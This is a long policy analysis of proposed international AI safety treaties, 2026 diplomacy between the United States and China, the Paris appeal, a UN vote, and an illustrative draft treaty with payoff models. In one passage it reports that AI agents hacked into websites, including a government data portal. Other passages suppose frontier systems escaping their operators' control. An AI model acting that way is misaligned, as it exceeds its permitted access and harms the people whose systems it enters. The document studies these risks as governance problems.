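Russia and the United States could decline a protocol on autonomous weapons and remain members of the convention in good standing, but they still had reasons to try to stop one. A protocol that about 100 states accepted would make the weapons less acceptable, as happened with landmines. Courts and allies might treat its rules as evidence of what the general laws of war already require. An American ally that joined might also refuse to take part in operations with American autonomous weapons. Opting out frees a government from the legal duty but not from these pressures, which it can avoid by using the consensus rule to block the protocol.

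A protocol without Russia and the United States would have some value, especially if China and the larger European arms producers accepted it. It could limit sales and set a standard for new weapons. A country like Ukraine might even join, since under Article 7 the protocol would not generally restrict it against an enemy that had stayed out. But for the same reason, the rules would probably not apply between Russia and Ukraine, whose war is the kind in which these weapons are most likely to spread. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't.

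The supporters could instead move to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Arms Trade Treaty took this route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. A week later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed. So a text adopted by vote can still attract a major power later, and is more likely to if that power helped to write it.

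An AI treaty that allows new options to be added later will face the same problem. If new options need consensus, any party can veto a rule that it would have been free to decline. If a majority can adopt them, the United States and China will each worry that the other's allies will draft an option meant to embarrass it, and either may refuse to join. Listing the most important options in the original treaty avoids much of this problem, because neither government could later stop another state from choosing one of them.

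## Proposed AI safety treaties and the talks under way

The Geneva talks concern only weapons. Researchers have proposed treaties on frontier AI in general, but no government has publicly adopted any of their drafts. In autumn 2026 governments took much smaller steps, none of which binds a state to any AI safety rule. The United States and China planned a channel for warning each other of incidents, six states signed an appeal from Paris, and a divided United Nations committee approved a draft resolution.

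None of the main treaty proposals combines a fixed core with a list of options from which each state declares its choices, and no other published AI safety treaty appears to do so. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, but it deals with human rights and does little about frontier AI.

### Five proposals compared

Most proposals set stricter duties for developers whose models exceed a threshold of training computation, the total number of calculations used to create a model. This total is a rough guide to what the model can do.

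*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds one, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify whole countries. In 2024 Villalobos and Maas proposed a framework convention, and so did Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

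| Proposal | Core duty | Threshold | What a state may choose | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audit models and developers, and pause work that poses an unacceptable risk | Training computation, with no number yet | No listed options | Trade and shared benefits to attract them |
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Prevent superintelligence and stop large training runs | Monitoring above 10²² calculations, a ban above 10²⁴ | No listed options | Sanctions and chip controls, with force as a last resort |
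| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Broad aims, with specific duties where states already agree | None set | Which later protocols to join | Market access and shared benefits to attract them |
| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Evaluate models and restrict the riskiest | "Tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, with no number | Which of nine possible protocols to join | A joint laboratory and shared benefits to attract them |
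| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Regulate civilian AI to an international minimum standard | Licences above 10²⁴ calculations | How to organise its own regulator | A ban on their AI products, and perhaps on selling them chips |

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft it published in November 2025 therefore sets very low limits. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the main rules are these:

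- A developer that wants to use more than 10²² calculations must report its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run.
- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- Owners must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
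- States must restrict research into more efficient training, because it would let developers reach dangerous abilities without passing the limits.

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train many new ones like them. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit.

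The chip rule leaves a small gap because the owner of a small private cluster could avoid monitoring. At their usual training speed, 16 H100 chips would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. The owner therefore could not train a forbidden model quickly without linking the cluster to many others.

Every party would have the same limits, but an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous decision. The council would approve short-notice inspections, so as MIRI describes the rule, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and by having both countries use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, during which the others could act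 to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The draft is much harsher on outsiders than the other proposals. Parties could impose sanctions and visa bans on a state that tried to build superintelligence. If these failed, or in an emergency, they could attack its facilities with cyber or military force. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the work stopped. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack anyway, so agreeing on rules first is better. But the Executive Council would review each attack, and its two members are the states most likely to attack. A government that remembers the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites would probably hide its data centres rather than trust such a review.

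Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and MIRI proposes reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested verification methods together.

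### Audits with the power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would allow large training runs only under supervision, mainly by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set the threshold for supervision and evaluate each model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

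They set no number for the threshold because they want more research first. The other proposals they review range from 10²¹ calculations, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. A single H100 could reach the lower figure in about a month, while a thousand would need more than nine months to reach the higher one. The lower threshold would cover many university laboratories, while the higher one would cover only well-funded developers. Miotti and Wasil's draft would have states review the limit at least once a year to keep it up to date.

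A more serious problem is who decides that a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. The United States and China would then have to trust each other's results. When the paper appeared in 2025, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

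The British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, partly because nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Two competent institutes could therefore test the same model and honestly reach opposite conclusions. The treaty would need a rule for settling such disagreements, for example a pause until an agreed third institute had repeated the test.

### Framework conventions and blank protocols

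Villalobos and Maas want one broad convention because they fear that separate treaties on separate AI problems would conflict. Scholefield and colleagues report that, to keep talks on later protocols from stalling, Villalobos and Maas would list the possible protocols at the start, with a timetable for each, and also settle then how to verify compliance and which institution will do it.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) goes some way towards a treaty with a common core and options. It lists nine possible protocols under three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, dealing with its risks, and making decisions about it that the world accepts as legitimate. It also proposes limits on AI development based on risk. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model whose risk was above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop one above an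 "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed.

A government deciding whether to join Cass-Beggs's convention would see a list of nine protocols but know only their subjects. It could not tell what a protocol on AI risks would cost its companies. It also could not tell which models the risk levels would affect, because terms like "tolerable" have no agreed measure. States would have to negotiate each level separately.

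### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would judge whether each country's regulation met a common minimum standard. It would leave licensing, and normally inspection, to national regulators, so governments with leading AI companies could keep foreign officials away from trade secrets. Poorer countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

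If a country let its companies train powerful models without a licence, the organisation would refuse to certify it, and certified countries would stop importing its AI products, including goods that contain its AI. They could also stop selling it advanced chips. Each country might have to write these restrictions into its law to keep its own certificate, so a government that kept trading with the offender would risk losing access to the other markets. Trager and colleagues argue that this solves the usual problem with sanctions, that every state prefers to let others impose them.

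A similar method already works in finance, where the Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The lists make foreign banks more cautious about dealing with those countries.

Of the five proposals, certification comes closest to a common core with national choices, because it sets one standard and largely lets each state decide how to meet it. But states would not choose from a list of options or declare their choices, so other governments would have to study each country's laws to learn how it met the standard. Certification has an advantage over the Council of Europe's convention and the Cape Town Convention, which both let a state join before anyone has checked that its laws work.

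The threat of lost trade would work poorly between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China would gain little from a certificate unless the United States lifted those controls, which it defends on security grounds. Certification also excludes AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect military rules to take longer and think civilian rules could serve as a trial for them.

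### Whether one defector could undo a treaty

The argument for giving every state the same duties is based on competition between developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but others continued, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. A state that could opt out might build the system the others had given up.

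Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and colleagues, argued in 2024 for looser arrangements. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary of these papers, the United States, China and the European Union are unlikely to agree on a single treaty soon because they compete with one another and regulate AI differently. Both groups prefer to strengthen the existing mix of international organisations, technical standards and summits. Different states would join different parts, and their voluntary commitments might lead to binding ones later.

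Among supporters of a treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reply that AI harms cross borders and that many researchers consider voluntary commitments inadequate. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will to act until a crisis suddenly creates it. That is a good reason to have a draft ready, but it doesn't show that rival governments would accept MIRI's draft. Scholefield and colleagues are more cautious and concede that people may act only after seeing concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now, which could build support for a treaty later.

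A hypothetical example illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 2 per cent chance a year of causing an AI disaster. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18 per cent. If nine join a treaty that cuts each member's risk to 0.1 per cent and the tenth refuses, the total falls to about 3 per cent. The tenth country accounts for most of the remaining risk, but the treaty has removed about five sixths of the original total.

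Partial membership could therefore be very valuable for preventing accidents and criminal misuse. MIRI, however, fears that superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it. If so, a country that kept working on it would eventually succeed, and the other nine would only have delayed the disaster. The case for identical duties is strongest for those who share MIRI's fear.

Only some duties have to be identical in every country. Each country would need the same limit on AI training and would have to let others check that it complies. Countries could have different kinds of regulators, and MIRI's draft treaty lets each state either create an enforcement agency or use an existing one. Letting countries set their own training limits would be dangerous, because developers could move to the country with the weakest limit.

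### The American–Chinese incident channel

The US and China have found it easier to discuss AI accidents than limits on AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China did not immediately say whether it accepted.

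Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own account. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the accounts were similar and that China's included a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. But the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. A treaty would need clearer wording, because MIRI's draft uses "superintelligence" to mean what states must never build.

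The channel addresses a fear on both sides. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers what would happen if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering them to. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Such an incident is quite plausible, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

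Much remains undecided. Stephen Wu, an investor whom The Straits Times also cites, asks whether the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November and that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. If they do, each would learn something about how the other judges a model, and any treaty based on national testing would require that knowledge.

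The American and Chinese governments fear accidents, but each also fears that the other will gain an advantage. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. The American representative rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council that month, according to the Russian outlet CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

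These fears influenced policy in the weeks before the next summit. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, partly against theft and smuggling. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed groups of countries. The United States also announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

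Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In a television interview reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

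Bessent's version would go further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But there is no joint text, so neither government can hold the other to Bessent's version, and nobody has defined a "major" military action. Two days after the summit, both countries accepted the compromise in Geneva that left open whether rules on autonomous weapons would be binding.

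Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the summit that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. That confidence could also make Trump less willing to accept limits, since a country that thinks it is winning has more to lose from stopping. The talks also depend on a fragile trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

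### The Paris appeal of 9 November

France took a different approach and invited companies to sign alongside governments. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI safety and security:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
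- ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
- four research and civil-society organisations.

The appeal's signatories did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The appeal remains open to new signatories.

They promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, accept responsibility and accountability, and share information and early warnings. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives more detail from the French presidency. Developers are to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut a model down. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would publish non-sensitive results.

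The appeal has no legal force. The Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement", and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the appeal has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The criticism is fair, though a directory would at least let outsiders see which developers had published test results. A treaty could later make the same disclosures compulsory.

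Other governments took part in the meeting but were not listed as signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of the Group of 20's work when Britain chairs it in 2027. The United States and China are not signatories to the Paris appeal, but both belong to the Group of 20, so Britain will have a chance to raise these ideas with them.

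### The divided vote at the United Nations

Later in November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a United Nations press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, reports 42. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but it probably took place on 24 November, the date Russia's mission gave, because Sputnik published its report before midnight that day in New York.

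The draft supports two bodies that the General Assembly set up in 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. It opposes control of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States and the European Union objected.

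The vote is poor evidence of how many states would accept an AI safety treaty. The draft contains no threshold, audit or inspection, and some governments may have voted against it mainly because Russia proposed it. Of the UN's 193 members, 79 voted in favour. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, 140 states backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024. Like the Russian draft, that resolution called for wider access for developing countries, so that aim alone can't explain the opposition in 2026.

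The committee's approval has no legal effect of its own. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but its resolutions are generally only recommendations to states.

The votes also did not split neatly into American and Chinese camps. India and Qatar supported the Russian draft, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. About a week earlier, the State Department had announced that both had signed the American-led declaration on supply chains. They evidently wanted secure access to American technology and a United Nations that represents countries without it. Neither text appears to impose legal duties, so supporting both committed them to little.

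## A worked draft for rival AI powers

The draft treaty below is an illustration. No government or research group has proposed it, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the reasoning easy to follow. It would bind two rival AI powers, A and B, and any other state that joined. It has five core articles and a one-page form on which each state declares its options.

### Which rules belong in the core

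A rule belongs in the core if one state's refusal would ruin its value for the others, and among the options if states can achieve the same goal by different means. The first test applies only to states that build frontier AI or host its data centres, because a country that does neither could ignore every rule in the draft with little effect on the others.

The duty to report incidents belongs in the core. If an AI system escapes from a company in A and breaks into hospital computers in B, B may mistake the accident for an attack unless A reports it. B also has little reason to report its own accidents to a rival that stays silent.

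Containment means the controls that stop a dangerous system from escaping and thieves from copying it. If one state refused, this rule would still help against ordinary accidents, but not against a system that nobody could stop once it escaped. The draft therefore puts containment in the common core.

Licensing and audit can vary more. Their purpose is to have someone other than the developer test a system before anyone uses it, and either a ministry or a licensed auditor can do that. The core therefore requires this test, using agreed methods that others can repeat, but lets each state choose the tester. It doesn't require a regulator independent of the government, because China's regulators answer to the Communist Party and a treaty won't change that.

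Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Righetti that a model that passes a test of a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. If a model passes, the draft therefore calls for a harder test, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, before the state has to stop the project.

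Monitoring has to be divided between the core and the options. Some of it is compulsory because if A refuses all monitoring, B probably will too. But sensors, inspectors and sealed records expose different secrets, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information showing whether a state complies can also give its rival a military advantage. The core therefore requires each state only to declare its large data centres and answer questions with evidence. Each state chooses on the form which more intrusive methods to accept.

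Dispute settlement also has two parts. Every party must discuss a complaint and accept conciliation, because a state that could refuse even to talk would leave the others unsure whether it was complying. Binding arbitration is optional, since the major military powers have consistently refused it on military matters.

The core articles might read as follows.

> 1. Each Party shall notify the others within 72 hours of learning that a frontier AI system under its jurisdiction has escaped its operator's control or caused serious harm abroad.
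> 2. Each Party shall ensure that every frontier AI system under its jurisdiction, including military systems, meets the containment standards in Annex A.
> 3. Each Party shall ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction uses a frontier AI system, even inside the company that developed it, before the tester named in the Party's declaration has examined the system.
> 4. Each Party shall declare its large AI data centres every year and shall answer another Party's compliance query with evidence within 14 days.
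> 5. Parties in dispute shall consult each other and, if they do not agree within 60 days, shall accept conciliation.

An annex would initially define a frontier AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That figure would soon be too high as training becomes more efficient. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by Heim and Koessler to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months, but two rivals would rarely agree that often. The draft therefore halves the threshold every year, to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, unless the parties agree on another figure, so a government could not keep the old threshold by refusing to negotiate.

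### Whether wider membership makes a treaty weaker

Options would let in states that a uniform treaty would keep out, but some scholars argue that admitting reluctant states weakens the rules for everyone.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to research that found states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes breaches. They argue that this is because states mostly sign treaties that demand little, much as a school orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid mistakes by playing easy pieces.

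In their model, two states agree to cut tariffs that start at 100 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. One possible response is to admit only states that are unlikely to cheat, accepting fewer members in return for deeper cuts. Downs and his co-authors wrote that they "do not know" whether states really face that choice.

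Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the supposed trade-off to an assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, vote on a single pollution limit. If all join, the sixth state's preferred limit wins. If only the five cleanest join, the third state's much stricter limit wins.

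In Gilligan's own model, each member can accept a different limit. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the four leaves total emissions at about 3.5 units. If the fifth state joins, it cuts its emissions only to 1.34, but the other four cut theirs further in return, and the total falls to about 2.2.

This result favors a treaty with options, but it depends on strong assumptions. In the model, one refusal by an invited state blocks the treaty for that round. Without this rule, the fifth state would rather stay out and enjoy the others' cuts. The states also have complete information, which two AI rivals lack. A clean factory stays clean even if a factory in another country is dirty, but a single state with weak containment could release a system that harms everyone. Gilligan's result therefore supports flexibility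 about testers and monitoring much better than flexibility about containment.

Later evidence is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021), a working paper, notes that the few studies comparing treaties at their creation found little sign of a trade-off. It then follows the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), as they grew. It finds that each increased trade between its members most when it had the fewest members, and that the effect eventually became statistically insignificant. The paper attributes this decline to deciding by consensus, which gives every new member a veto. Its evidence comes from only two closely related organisations, but the explanation is plausible and gives drafters a reason to avoid vetoes.

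Timing may also affect the trade-off between breadth and depth. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups face it in their first trade agreement, when their preferences differ most, but expect no such trade-off in later ones. In the climate model of *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), states can have a treaty that is both broad and deep if they care enough about the future. A government that expects to win an AI race within a few years may not care much about a treaty's benefits in ten years. A and B should therefore settle the core with the few other states that build frontier AI, and let the rest join later without a veto.

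### Payoffs for two rivals

The treaty may still burden A and B very unequally. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a treaty offering every state the same terms wastes incentives on states that would have joined for less. Separate deals between pairs of states avoid this but require much more negotiating. Matched options are a compromise, since one negotiation can produce different terms for different pairs.

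Suppose that having no treaty is worth 0 to both states, and that the annual payoffs are these:

- The core gives each state 4 and costs it 1.
- Inspection of a state gives its rival 3. It costs the inspected state 7 if that state is A, and 2 if it is B.
- Remote monitoring of a state gives its rival 2 and costs the monitored state 1.

Inspection could do A so much harm because its military and commercial work share the same buildings. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of problem is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state complies, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

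| Treaty | A gets | B gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core and compulsory inspection | 4 − 1 + 3 − 7 = −1 | 4 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 4 | A stays out, so both get 0 |
| Core and unmatched options | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Both decline every option |
| Core and matched monitoring | 4 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 4 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Both accept monitoring |

When the options are unmatched, a state that accepts monitoring loses 1 and its rival gets the whole benefit, so neither accepts. Matching gives each state a reason to accept, because it can receive its rival's data only by providing its own. Accepting is also safe, because if the rival declines, monitoring doesn't apply between the two and the state loses nothing. Matching doesn't make inspection worthwhile for A, which would still lose 7 to gain 3.

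Compulsory monitoring would also give A and B 4 each, but matching has an advantage when a third state joins. If that state would lose 5 from monitoring, it can decline the option and still accept the core. A and B can also end monitoring between themselves without leaving the treaty.

### Rewards for strong choices

The two rivals could do better than 4 each. A gains 3 from inspecting B, and B loses only 2. If A gave B something worth 2.5 in return, and lost 2.5 by providing it, both would end up with 4.5. A might offer licences to buy advanced chips, access to test methods or a share of safety research.

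Rewards can attract members. Across more than 200 environmental treaties, those that offered assistance drew more participants, and monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter states. But a promise of later rewards is hard to enforce. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on agreements about advanced AI, lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the main obstacles. A could learn what it wanted from the first inspections and then stop supplying chips. The draft would therefore require A to deliver the reward in quarterly instalments and allow B to stop the inspections if an instalment failed to arrive.

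Pride may be a bigger obstacle than distrust. B's government would have to explain at home why A's inspectors could enter the country while its own could not visit A. Washington and Beijing might both reject such a bargain even if it left them better off.

### What undetected cheating changes

The payoffs so far assume that both states comply. If A secretly breaks the core while B complies, A avoids the loss of 1 from complying and gets 4 instead of 3. B loses 1, gains nothing, and ends up with −1. B has the same incentive to cheat. If neither can detect cheating, both will be inclined to cheat, and the treaty will be worth 0 to each.

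Suppose B always complies but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A is cheating undetected. B values the core alone at 1, the average of 3 and −1. Monitoring is now worth much more to B than it was when everyone was honest. If A deceives the sensors, B gets −2, because it bears the burdens of both the core and monitoring and gains only false reassurance. If good monitoring cuts the chance of undetected cheating to 10 per cent, B can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2, or 3.4.

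If poor monitoring left the chance at 50 per cent, the treaty would be worth 1 to B, the same as without monitoring. If the chance rose above 67 per cent, B would be better off with no treaty than with a monitored one. A and B should therefore test their sensors together before either relies on them.

Naval arms control shows how far states may go in breaking a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, limited the size of warships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom cite research showing that Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent and that two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit. Domestic politics discouraged the United States from responding to the Japanese violations it knew about. It failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and an AI training run would be much easier to hide than a cruiser.

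The draft can make a secret programme harder to hide, though it can't guarantee that B would discover one. A state may exempt its military data centres from monitoring if it declares how many advanced chips they hold. If A declared 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, those sites would need roughly 70 megawatts. If satellite images suggested that they were using 700, B would have good reason to ask questions. B would still have to rely on its own intelligence service and on whistleblowers in A to find any site that A had not declared.

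*Treaty-Following AI* proposes another safeguard, in which states deploy AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. This could reduce breaches by systems already in use, including those that exploit legal loopholes, but it would do less about secret training. B would also need proof that A had not altered its agents, which could require the kind of access that A refuses to give inspectors.

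### The declaration form

Each state would complete this form when it ratifies.

**Declaration of options (illustrative)**

State: ____________ Date: ____________

| Subject | Choices | If left blank | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tester of frontier AI systems | (a) Government body; (b) licensed auditors; (c) another party's testing body | (a) | None |
| 2. Remote monitoring of declared data centres | Accept or decline | Accepted | Both must accept |
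| 3. Routine inspection of declared data centres | Accept or decline | Declined | Both must accept, unless they agree on a reward |
| 4. Military data centres outside 2 and 3 | None, or the number of advanced chips they hold | None | None |
| 5. Evidence if an answer to a query does not settle it | (a) A visit with sensitive equipment covered; (b) sealed records, which experts from a third state read | (b) | None |
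| 6. Binding arbitration | (a) All disputes; (b) all except military activities; (c) none | (b) | Covers only disputes both accept |

- **Attachments:** the national law that gives effect to each choice, the name and powers of the tester, and a contact who answers at any hour.
- **Changes:** a stricter choice takes effect after 30 days. A weaker one takes effect after 12 months, or when any query open at that time has closed, if that is later.
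- **Wording:** text outside the boxes has no legal effect.

The draft includes monitoring and arbitration by default, so a state that wants neither must publicly opt out of both. According to Climate Home News's summary of Galbraith's research, only a small percentage of states accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction when a treaty makes it an opt-in. The European Society of International Law's *Behavioral International Law and Economics* attributes the power of defaults to people's general preference for the status quo.

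That evidence may not apply well to the two main parties. Opinio Juris (2015) describes Galbraith's study as one of human-rights treaties, which rarely involve military secrets. American and Chinese lawyers would examine every box on the form, and their governments would probably override any default they disliked. The defaults would matter more for smaller members. Inspection is the exception, because a government that found it had accepted foreign inspectors by saying nothing might leave the treaty.

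The fixed choices are meant to prevent vague declarations. A state could not write "other appropriate measures", as the Council of Europe's AI convention allows. If a form lacked its attachments, the depositary would return it within 30 days, and the state would not become a party until it supplied them. The annexes would need equally exact definitions. The Washington treaty never defined "naval base" or "fortification", which made it harder to say when Japan had broken its promise not to fortify certain Pacific islands.

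The rule on changes deals with a state that suddenly wants to hide something. Suppose A makes a breakthrough and gives notice on 1 May 2030 that it declines monitoring. The sensors stay in place until 1 May 2031. Ten thousand H100 chips would need about 290 days to reach the draft's initial threshold, so a run started on them on the day of the notice would reach it while the sensors were still working. A larger cluster would reach it sooner. A could switch the sensors off at once, but that would be an open breach, and B would know immediately.

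### Enforcement against a leading AI power

Scholars disagree about how to respond when a state appears to break a treaty. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs, Rocke and Barsoom criticise, think most breaches come from unclear terms, weak administration or changed circumstances, so talks and practical help are more useful than punishment. Their critics reply that this works mainly for treaties that demand little. The draft starts with talks, because some breaches will be honest mistakes, and moves to penalties if talks fail:

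1. **Query.** A party asks another to explain something, and the answer is due in 14 days.
2. **Inspection.** If the answer does not settle the matter, the accused state has 30 days to provide the evidence it chose in item 5 of the form.
3. **Suspension of matched benefits.** The complaining state stops providing the rewards that the two exchange for matched choices.
4. **Joint measures.** Two thirds of the other parties can vote to restrict trade in AI chips and products. The accused state has no vote.
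5. **Withdrawal.** Any party can leave after 12 months' notice.

Suppose B's satellites find a new high-voltage line running to an undeclared site in A, and A is the world's leading AI power.

A can answer B's query by claiming that the site is an aluminium smelter. B can publish satellite images to dispute this, but it would hesitate to reveal an intercepted message or a spy. Even so, A's answer is a formal statement, and if it is false, A has committed a second breach. If an official just forgot to list the site, the matter can end here without embarrassing anyone. To prevent harassment, the draft would limit each party to five queries a year about any one state.

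Inspection is harder to obtain from A, which declined routine visits because it would lose 7 from them. A might accept rare visits. If each state expected one visit every ten years, and the losses and gains fell in proportion, A would lose 0.7 a year and gain 0.3, so its payoff would fall only from 4 to 3.6. But the losses may not fall in proportion, because inspectors can't forget what they have seen, and a single visit could do most of the damage. The form therefore offers sealed records as an alternative. A and B would still have to agree on a third state with enough expertise, and A could refuse to hand anything over. B would then know little more about the site, though the other parties would know that A had refused.

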